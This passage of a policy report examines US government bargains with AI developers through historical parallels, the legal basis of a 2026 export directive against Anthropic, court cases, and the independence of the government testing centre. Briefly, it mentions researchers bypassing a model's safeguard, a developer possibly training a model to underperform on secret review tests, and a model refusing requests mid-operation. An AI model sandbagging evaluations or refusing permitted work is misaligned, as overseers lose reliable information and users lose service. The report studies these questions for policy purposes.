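The auditors' findings about the Pentagon itself apply more widely. Contracting offices had no process to verify a company's security before awarding a contract, and they did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. In one case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud service and in webmail for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly. Officials had reason to worry before the audit began, because 126 contractors had reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018.

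### The cost of checking

In 2019 the Pentagon also established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to show that they meet the standard. Companies with less sensitive work can assess themselves, but the Pentagon planned to require many others to get a certificate from an independent assessor.

Turning this into a contract requirement took six years. An interim rule took effect on 30 November 2020, but it applied to existing contracts only if the Pentagon extended them, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*. The final contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025. Skadden's *DoD Finalizes DFARS Cybersecurity Certification Rule* (2025) reports that it required companies to affirm their compliance annually as a condition of winning affected contracts, and that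 its requirements were phased in over three years. Full compliance was due by 10 November 2028, nine years after the programme began.

The independent assessments were due to become mandatory for many contractors on 10 November 2026. In July the Pentagon suspended that phase but kept the self-assessments, and gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Government research had suggested that the requirement would drive many companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

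The suspension was still in force at the end of August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Contractors still had to meet the security standard, but the Pentagon had put off the general requirement for outside checks. Some of the benefit may survive. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a company that sells these assessments, had already obtained certification or were still working towards it.

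These costs are a poor guide to the cost of checking frontier AI developers. The Pentagon has thousands of suppliers, many of them too small to employ a security specialist. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they have far more money. But the Pentagon started with a settled standard to check against, which assessors of AI safeguards still lack.

### Stronger encryption in return for spare keys

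Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. In the mid-1990s, United States export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies sell mass-market software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers.

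Software companies wanted to export stronger encryption, while the FBI and the intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read intercepted messages. On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced a bargain. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys, if they committed to building "key recovery" into later products. Under key recovery, a trusted third party, or sometimes a separate office inside the customer's own organisation, can unlock the customer's data for police with legal authority.

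President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's in November, and Commerce published the terms on 30 December. They worked in stages:

- The government reviewed the 56-bit product once.
- The company submitted a plan with milestones for developing and selling products with key recovery.
- Officials allowed exports for six months and renewed the permission if the company met its milestones.
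- After two years, at the end of 1998, companies could no longer export 56-bit products without key recovery.

Products that already had approved key recovery could use keys of any length. The day after Gore's statement, IBM and ten other companies announced an alliance to develop key recovery technology, and dozens of companies eventually submitted plans.

This bargain was better designed than most of those over AI. The main terms were public, although each company negotiated its own milestones. The six-month renewals also meant that a company that neglected its promise would soon lose what it had gained, which avoided the weakness of accelerated drug approval. However, these terms did not address whether key recovery was a good idea.

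### Why key recovery was a mistake

In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee recommended making 56-bit encryption easy to export. But it considered escrowed encryption, in which someone else holds a copy of the key, too untested for the government to promote aggressively, and suggested that the government try it on its own communications first.

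In May 1997, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Abelson and Anderson, published the fullest technical objection, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They started from what law enforcement wanted, which was access to live communications and stored files at any hour, within about two hours of a request, without the user's knowledge, and in products used around the world.

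Any key recovery system creates a second way to read the data, which the user can't control. A secure system might create a fresh key for each conversation and destroy it afterwards, so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Key recovery requires somebody to keep a means of reading them. Whoever keeps it becomes a very attractive target, because a single break-in or bribed employee could expose a huge number of customers.

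Abelson and colleagues also objected to the scale. A worldwide system would have to connect thousands of products and recovery agents with tens of thousands of law enforcement agencies, and distinguish genuine requests from forged ones within hours. They argued that nobody knew how to build such a system securely, and that it would be enormously expensive even if somebody did. They did not claim to have proved it impossible.

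Businesses wanted a form of key recovery for their own files, in case an employee lost a key or left the company. They had much less use for it in phone calls and other live communications, because a caller who can't decrypt a conversation can call again. The government was asking companies to build a feature that served investigators more than customers.

The FBI's concern was still legitimate, because a court order for a wiretap is little use if agents can't understand what they record. But a careful criminal could avoid key recovery by using a product without it. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The count shows what buyers could find, but not how well the products worked or how many of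 them people bought.

The government's offer was also losing value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. By then, companies were promising an unpopular feature in exchange for permission to sell encryption that a criminal with a similar budget could break.

In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products and let companies export stronger ones to customers such as insurers and online merchants. A year later it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most of the world after a technical review, and the rule took effect in January 2000. Exporters' fear of losing sales probably influenced the administration more than the cryptographers' argument did, but the two were connected, because foreign customers had little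 reason to buy a product with a spare key under an arrangement designed in Washington. Bills in Congress and lawsuits over whether code is speech added to the pressure.

The older limits on key length weakened web security long after they ended. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) found that many web servers still accepted the weak "export-grade" settings of the 1990s. An attacker could trick a browser and a server into using those settings, and the researchers estimated that breaking one common setting would expose connections to 7% of the million most popular sites that used encryption.

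### What made governments stop trusting companies

| | Fraud reporting | Contractor cybersecurity | Encryption exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's part | Report its own violations | Meet a security standard | Build in key recovery |
| The government's part | Possible leniency | Defence contracts | Permission to export 56-bit products |
| What undermined the arrangement | Few reports, while fraud cases continued | Security incidents and failed audits | Technical flaws in the demand, and foreign competition |
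| What replaced it | A duty to disclose, 2008 | Certification, partly suspended in 2026 | Exports of strong encryption after review, 2000 |

In both defence cases, officials had relied on companies to report their own failings. They moved towards compulsion or inspection once other sources contradicted the reassuring impression this gave. Prosecutors could compare two disclosures a year with their own caseload, and auditors could inspect a network that its owner had promised was secure. Governments have similar sources for AI, such as UK AISI's testers and the Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguard. A government that relies only on a developer for information about its model may go on trusting that developer for years, as the Pentagon did with its suppliers.

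More verification would not have fixed the encryption bargain. Officials checked every six months whether a company was making progress towards key recovery, so a company with a perfect record would only have delivered a harmful feature sooner. The risk in AI is that officials will ask for something that developers can't build or that creates a new danger. Developers can't build safeguards that nobody could bypass, which officials reportedly demanded in June 2026. Government copies of models without safeguards could create a new danger if testers store them badly, because a thief would get the dangerous version directly, much like a thief who robbed a key recovery agent.

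Foreign competition may weaken an AI bargain less than it weakened the encryption bargain. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and a small foreign company could turn it into a product. A frontier model takes far more money and computing power to reproduce, so an American restriction can keep a capability scarce until foreign developers catch up. But Anthropic's own tests suggested that a Chinese model could already find the flaws at issue in June.

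Abelson and colleagues could criticise key recovery seven months into the bargain because the government had published what it wanted. Outside experts can't do the same for the August framework while its text remains secret. If it contains a similar mistake, developers are the most likely to notice, but they may be reluctant to offend the officials reviewing their next model.

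## Who can hold the parties to account?

Courts have little room to review the June directive, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law that governs other agencies' decisions. They have even less to review when a company agrees to a request. Congress and the public could still hold the parties to account, but they would need to know what officials asked for and why.

### The powers behind the June directive

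Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a regulation, section 744.22(b). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, sets out the rule in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under it, BIS can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specific exports, but only if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

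The same regulation helps explain why Anthropic negotiated. Officials review licence applications under it with a "presumption of denial", so an application to serve its foreign customers would probably have been refused. Persuading Lutnick to withdraw the requirement was a much better option.

The directive covered every foreign person, although the regulation concerns particular countries' military intelligence. Officials could answer that a hostile intelligence service can open an account through a front company in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

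The other ground is section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Agencies first identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, through a process that must include public notice and comment. The commerce secretary then controls those technologies, and can do so temporarily by "informing a person that a license is required".

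Congress authorised letters to single companies, but only for technologies that agencies have already identified. On 18 June, four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the public process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass that process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem.

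Unlike the regulation, the statute has no list of named countries, but it calls for a public process first, which the regulation does not require. Each therefore seems to fill a gap in the other, and a court would have to decide whether the government can combine them into a power that neither clearly gives it alone.

Before the letter became public, the analysts at Just Security guessed that it relied on a power to control exports linked to weapons of mass destruction. They were wrong, but their main criticism still applies. They wrote that earlier private letters typically covered sales to specific buyers and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. They thought the department could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat publicly and listing the steps that would resolve it.

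### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both grounds apply only if giving someone access to a model on Anthropic's servers is an export or a similar transfer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology inside it.

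Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but thinks its strength depends on what exactly it is controlling:

- A control on the model's weights is the easiest to defend, but it would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguard.
- A control on dangerous answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, is arguable, but most answers contain nothing of the kind.
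- A ban on all foreign access needs a further argument, that Anthropic's filters are too weak to keep the dangerous answers from getting out.

The legality of the ban would then depend partly on how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was, the question on which Anthropic and the government disagreed most.

Some export lawyers see much less of a problem. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case "persuasive". Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials fear that a jailbreak will give foreigners a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. This is sensible in an emergency, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But it assumes that access counts as an export, which is the point in dispute.

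Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the directive before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by other departments. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have told officials something more worrying about the model itself, but the department has not published its assessment.

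### Why a court might not intervene

A company can normally challenge a federal agency's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A judge decides whether the agency followed the required steps, stayed within the powers its statute gives it and had adequate reasons. But the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from the APA's sections on rule-making and court review, with narrow exceptions.

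A challenger can still argue that the government acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but such claims are very hard to win. In the leading example, the Commerce Department had cut off a Xinjiang textile company from American exports over alleged forced labour. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that a challenger must show that the agency plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute, not just that it misread the law. The court repeated an earlier court's description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate long shot. It also owed the government extra deference because the case concerned national security and foreign policy.

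That decision weakens several arguments against the June directive. The argument about remote access relies heavily on BIS's own regulations and opinions, but Katsas doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* merely by breaking its own rules. Critics also cite the House's bill on remote access as evidence that existing law does not cover such access, but the court gave no weight to the textile company's similar argument from a pending bill.

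Arguments based on the statute have a better chance of succeeding. One is that agencies never identified frontier models through the public process. Another is that section 4817 does not let the secretary control the "informational materials" that sanctions law protects, such as publications. If Fable 5's answers count as informational materials, the government could not use that section to restrict them, though it could still try to rely on the military intelligence regulation.

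The Supreme Court may have helped challengers a little in 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects the ruling to bring more litigation and considers it particularly worrying for agencies that rely on broad terms such as "national security". But the textile company lost under a separate, stricter test, and in 2025 the Supreme Court repeated the football comparison in a case about nuclear waste.

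One customer did try to get a ruling on the directive. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company argued the directive exceeded the export control statute.

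Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped its case once access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. An 18-day restriction can do serious damage and still end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

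### What the Pentagon case revealed

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what ordinary court review can reveal. The government had labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government had to submit the administrative record, the documents justifying its actions. The judge called the record "slim". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found the designation was unlawful retaliation.

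Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington in September, when a divided appeals panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

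The two results make it hard to predict how judges will treat the next dispute. The California case did at least force the government to show its evidence. Because the APA's review provisions do not cover export controls, a challenger to the June directive would have much more trouble obtaining the equivalent file, which might be thorough or as thin as the Pentagon's.

### When does a request become coercion?

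OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6, not an order. American law protects people even from some official requests, mainly through the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Officials may generally try to persuade a company, but they may not use threats to suppress speech.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The commission argued that it was only giving advice and had no power to ban anything. The Court looked at the practical effect and found an unlawful system of informal censorship. The distributor in the case had complied, and the publishers whose books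 had disappeared from the shelves brought the suit.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered in a private meeting to overlook some of an insurer's technical violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. To decide whether an official has coerced a company, judges consider the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. But an appeals court later gave the regulator immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

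Some of these signs of coercion are present in the AI cases. The government had just used export controls against Anthropic when it approached OpenAI. In July Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who skip the process in the June order. This warning is close to an official statement of the consequences of refusing a programme that the White House calls voluntary. Kessler gave it after GPT-5.6's release, however, so it is better evidence of pressure on later models.

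A user who sued over such pressure would also have to prove that it caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' pressure on platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not linked that pressure to restrictions they were likely to face in future. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them.

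A customer who had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6 would face the same difficulty. OpenAI said publicly that it limited the preview at the government's request, which is better evidence than the users in *Murthy* had. But the company had also planned two more weeks of its own testing, so the government could argue that the customer would have waited anyway. And once the model was on general sale, a court order would have achieved nothing unless the customer could show that another such delay was likely.

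### Is a model speech?

These cases help AI companies only if officials are restricting speech. The Pentagon dispute clearly meets that condition, because the California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. EFF, the digital rights group, argued that the government was punishing the company for publicly refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do to computer networks, not because of any opinion the company had expressed.

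OpenAI could respond that software is speech, an argument courts took seriously during the encryption disputes of the 1990s. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without a licence, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

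That reasoning applies better to source code than to model weights, which people don't read to learn ideas. Courts have also allowed governments to regulate what code does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was partly speech. A restriction on a model's ability to break into networks might survive a legal challenge on similar grounds.

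The model's answers look more like speech, and users may have a right to receive them. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected. The speech argument would be much stronger if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a secret process makes such demands easy to imagine, but it gives no examples.

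### Why companies seldom sue

Even a company with a good case may prefer to settle. A developer releases several models a year and may need the same officials' cooperation each time, so winning a lawsuit over one model could make the next launch harder. A company that sued would also have to explain in open court what its model can do and how people got past the safeguards.

The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic worked with the government instead of challenging the export controls in court, and suggests that other businesses may also get faster and better results that way. The dates support this, since the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, while Anthropic waited about six months for the California court's final judgment against the Pentagon and then lost in Washington. When The Next Web asked Anthropic about Legion's lawsuit, the company pointed to an earlier statement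 that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

Anthropic's willingness to sue the Pentagon fits the same explanation. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, so Anthropic had little goodwill left to protect there, though it still needed the Commerce Department. If companies sue mainly after a relationship has broken down, courts will rarely examine the bargains that both sides want to keep, including those that harm customers or competitors.

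### What Congress and the public can find out

Outsiders cannot enforce the June order themselves, because section 5(c) rules this out, as presidential orders usually do. If officials kept a model for 45 days when the order allows 30, the developer could not sue for breach of the order. A hospital that officials left off a list of trusted partners could not sue for breach either. Both could still bring any claim they had under the Constitution or a statute.

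Without enforceable rights, public scrutiny matters more, but the August framework is secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework's tests and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies it most affects, had reviewed a draft. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other. Nobody has reported anything like this, but outsiders would have trouble ruling it out under the present arrangement.

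Both left and right have objected to this secrecy. The Center for American Progress, which accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, reports that several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued in June that such opaque decisions conflict with the rule of law, and objected that no one had seen the directive coming. The House letter to Lutnick was bipartisan. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

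Congress has some tools. The export control statute requires a report to eight committees at least every 180 days on actions under section 4817, which Lutnick cited in June. It also requires advance notice to Congress of proposed changes to the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't change the regulations, so the notice requirement doesn't apply. Members can also use the budget, since BIS wants to increase its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. A committee can subpoena documents, though this usually needs the support of its majority.

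Members of the public can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, because the export control statute's exemption from the APA doesn't cover requests under that act. They can expect long delays and heavy redactions, as Public Citizen found with the Pfizer agreement. The government can withhold classified material and confidential business information, and export control law separately protects licence applications.

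### What the government could safely publish

The best reason for secrecy is that some of the framework's tests are classified. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. A foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack American testers know how to detect. But this justifies hiding only the tests and perhaps the precise threshold, and much of the framework is presumably about procedure.

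Trade secrets are a good reason to protect what a company submits, such as its model weights or details of its safeguards, but a poor reason to withhold general instructions that the government wrote for every developer.

Publication need not slow officials down, though they might also object that it would. The government could post an existing document online in a day and revise it whenever it liked, whereas a formal rule with public consultation could take years.

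| Part of the process | What the government could publish | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need review | A general description of the abilities that matter | Test questions and exact thresholds |
| Timetable | When the 30 days start and end, and who can extend them | Unannounced launch dates |
| Access to models | Who may use a submitted model, and for what | Security details of the test sites |
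| Trusted partners | The rules for choosing them, and a list of most partners | Names that would reveal a weak point |
| Disagreements | How a developer can contest a finding, and who decides | The technical evidence, where it is sensitive |
| Results | Yearly totals of reviews, delays and serious flaws | Flaws that the developer has not yet fixed |

Other governments already publish material of this kind. Britain's Huawei board counted defects without explaining how to exploit them, and a Chinese standard sets the share of a chatbot's answers that must pass. Even the results for a particular model could eventually be published. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and AI testers could do the same with jailbreaks.

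## Do these bargains favour the largest companies or weaken the tester?

Publishing the August framework would also end the advantage that a few large companies have over their competitors from knowing what it says. Critics of this advantage often also complain that CAISI, the government's testing centre, depends too heavily on the companies it tests, and that officials reward companies they like and punish those they don't.

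These problems don't always go together. Anthropic was among the few companies that saw the framework in August, but in June it had been the only one under export controls. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, moving the testers closer to the White House might make them less dependent on the companies, but it would make favouritism easier.

### What large companies gain

The White House previewed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

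A company that knows the terms can plan its final safeguards and marketing around a 30-day review, while a smaller developer of closed models has to guess whether the framework covers it. Waiting is also harder on a small company. Suppose a startup spends $10 million a month and has only one product ready to sell. It would spend $10 million during a 30-day review before earning anything, whereas a large developer would still have income from its older models.

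Government review could also become a selling point. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source developers worry the framework will entrench "government-approved" closed models. The White House says it isn't approving any models, but a hospital choosing between two similar ones might reasonably pick the one that government experts had examined.

Staged releases can also favour large customers. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, began with 12 American technology and financial firms and then added about 40 American software companies, according to Herrera and Nolan. Starting with these companies made sense because so many other organisations run their software. But a small bank that maintains its own systems had to wait while its largest competitors searched their own systems for weaknesses.

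The main reply is that companies outside the framework also avoid its delays and costs. A startup whose model reads invoices has no reason to deal with the NSA. A handful of companies can build models near the frontier, so any review of those models will involve few firms, and they will bear most of the burden. Nolan notes that leaving out open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up.

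This reply works better for small developers than for open-weight ones, which are not always small. Nvidia, which attended the August meeting, publishes open-weight models, as do the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models worry Washington most, by Nolan's account. Exempting open-weight models therefore makes the review less useful for security. It may not help their developers much either, because they don't know whether they could submit a model. If customers start to expect a review, developers that can't get one will be at a disadvantage.

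The evidence shows that large companies got information first, but not yet that they won customers because of it. Better evidence would be a buyer that accepts only reviewed models, or a small developer that postponed a launch because it could not find out the rules.

### Can CAISI test companies it depends on?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. CAISI isn't a full regulator, because it can't block a model. But its findings inform officials who can restrict one, so biased testing could have similar effects.

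CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours for automated attacks on GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this one kind of test on one model would cost $1.4 million, or 14% of CAISI's yearly budget.

Companies fill part of the gap. Anthropic promised staff and computing power in June. Microsoft said that it and CAISI would develop shared datasets and workflows for testing Microsoft's own models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A company that helps design its own tests knows roughly what they will cover. Even if it never exploits this knowledge, it will probably think first of the dangers it has already guarded against. CAISI could reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret from the company.

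CAISI also needs the companies' goodwill because they can withdraw from the testing agreements. A tester who expects the office to lose access to the next model after a harsh report may soften the report without being asked. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", which sounds more like a consultant's work than an inspector's.

Without the companies' help, CAISI could hardly test unreleased models. Only the developers have the weights, and their engineers know best how the safeguards work. Testers who rely on a company can still publish findings that embarrass it. Staff at Britain's Huawei evaluation centre did so while on the company's payroll, with outside experts reviewing their work and a board publishing the results. CAISI's independence may likewise depend more on who can change its reports than on who pays for the computers.

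The tester is also tied to industry through expertise, since much of the experience of building frontier models is inside the companies. When the Biden administration appointed the leaders of CAISI's predecessor, a White House official argued for recruiting experts "from civil society to tech innovators", according to the US Department of Commerce. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining.

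Burns once worked for Anthropic, so hiring him would have raised the usual worry about staff moving between industry and government, but dropping him for that reason would raise a worry about politics. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction, so there is little support for either suspicion.

### Reporting to the White House

CAISI's ties to the White House grew during 2026. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The two officials' offices later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

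In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the change was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who requested anonymity. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), may describe the October plan or a wider arrangement.

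The centre was already weak. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Administration officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of Congress began asking about the lack of publications in August.

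Dependence on politicians creates different dangers from dependence on industry. A tester that needs companies' goodwill will probably be too lenient, especially towards the companies it needs most. Political pressure can make a tester either too lenient or too harsh. Officials might want it to play down a serious flaw before a summit, or to exaggerate a minor one because they are angry with the developer. A later administration might want the opposite.

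Political pressure and dependence on companies also need different remedies. More public money and a legal right to examine models would make CAISI less dependent on companies. Neither would protect it from the White House, which could still replace its director or tell it what to publish. A fixed term for the director, a duty to publish and a record of who changed a report are more likely to protect it from political pressure.

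Some contact with the White House is useful. According to the Associated Press, supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Elected officials should also decide how much risk the country accepts, but how often a safeguard fails in testing is a factual question, and the answer shouldn't depend on who is president. Informal reporting makes it harder to separate decisions about risk from test results because it may leave no record of what officials asked the testers to do. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who wants civilian-led oversight of frontier AI, told Nolan that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

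The critics in the Associated Press story feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings, but cited no instance of it. The evidence so far concerns who the testers answer to and does not show that anyone has changed a result.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

There is much more evidence of officials punishing a company in a dispute over a military contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

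On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California observed in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

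More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March, but the next morning one of his under secretaries wrote to the company about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing that Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, which is why two courts heard the dispute. In August, Lin struck down one of the designations, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

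The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, which it said threatened only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September it upheld that designation and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

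The two courts considered different risks. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, so the company had no obvious means of sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, feared that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during a military operation. That could happen without Anthropic interfering, because a model can refuse a request on its own.

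Katsas's concern is a sensible reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to treat the developer as a security threat. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision. Morse expects the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

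A threat can also do damage beyond its legal reach. Government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A contractor that had read Hegseth's announcement would have thought it could not. Anthropic says the Washington designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

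### Did OpenAI get better treatment?

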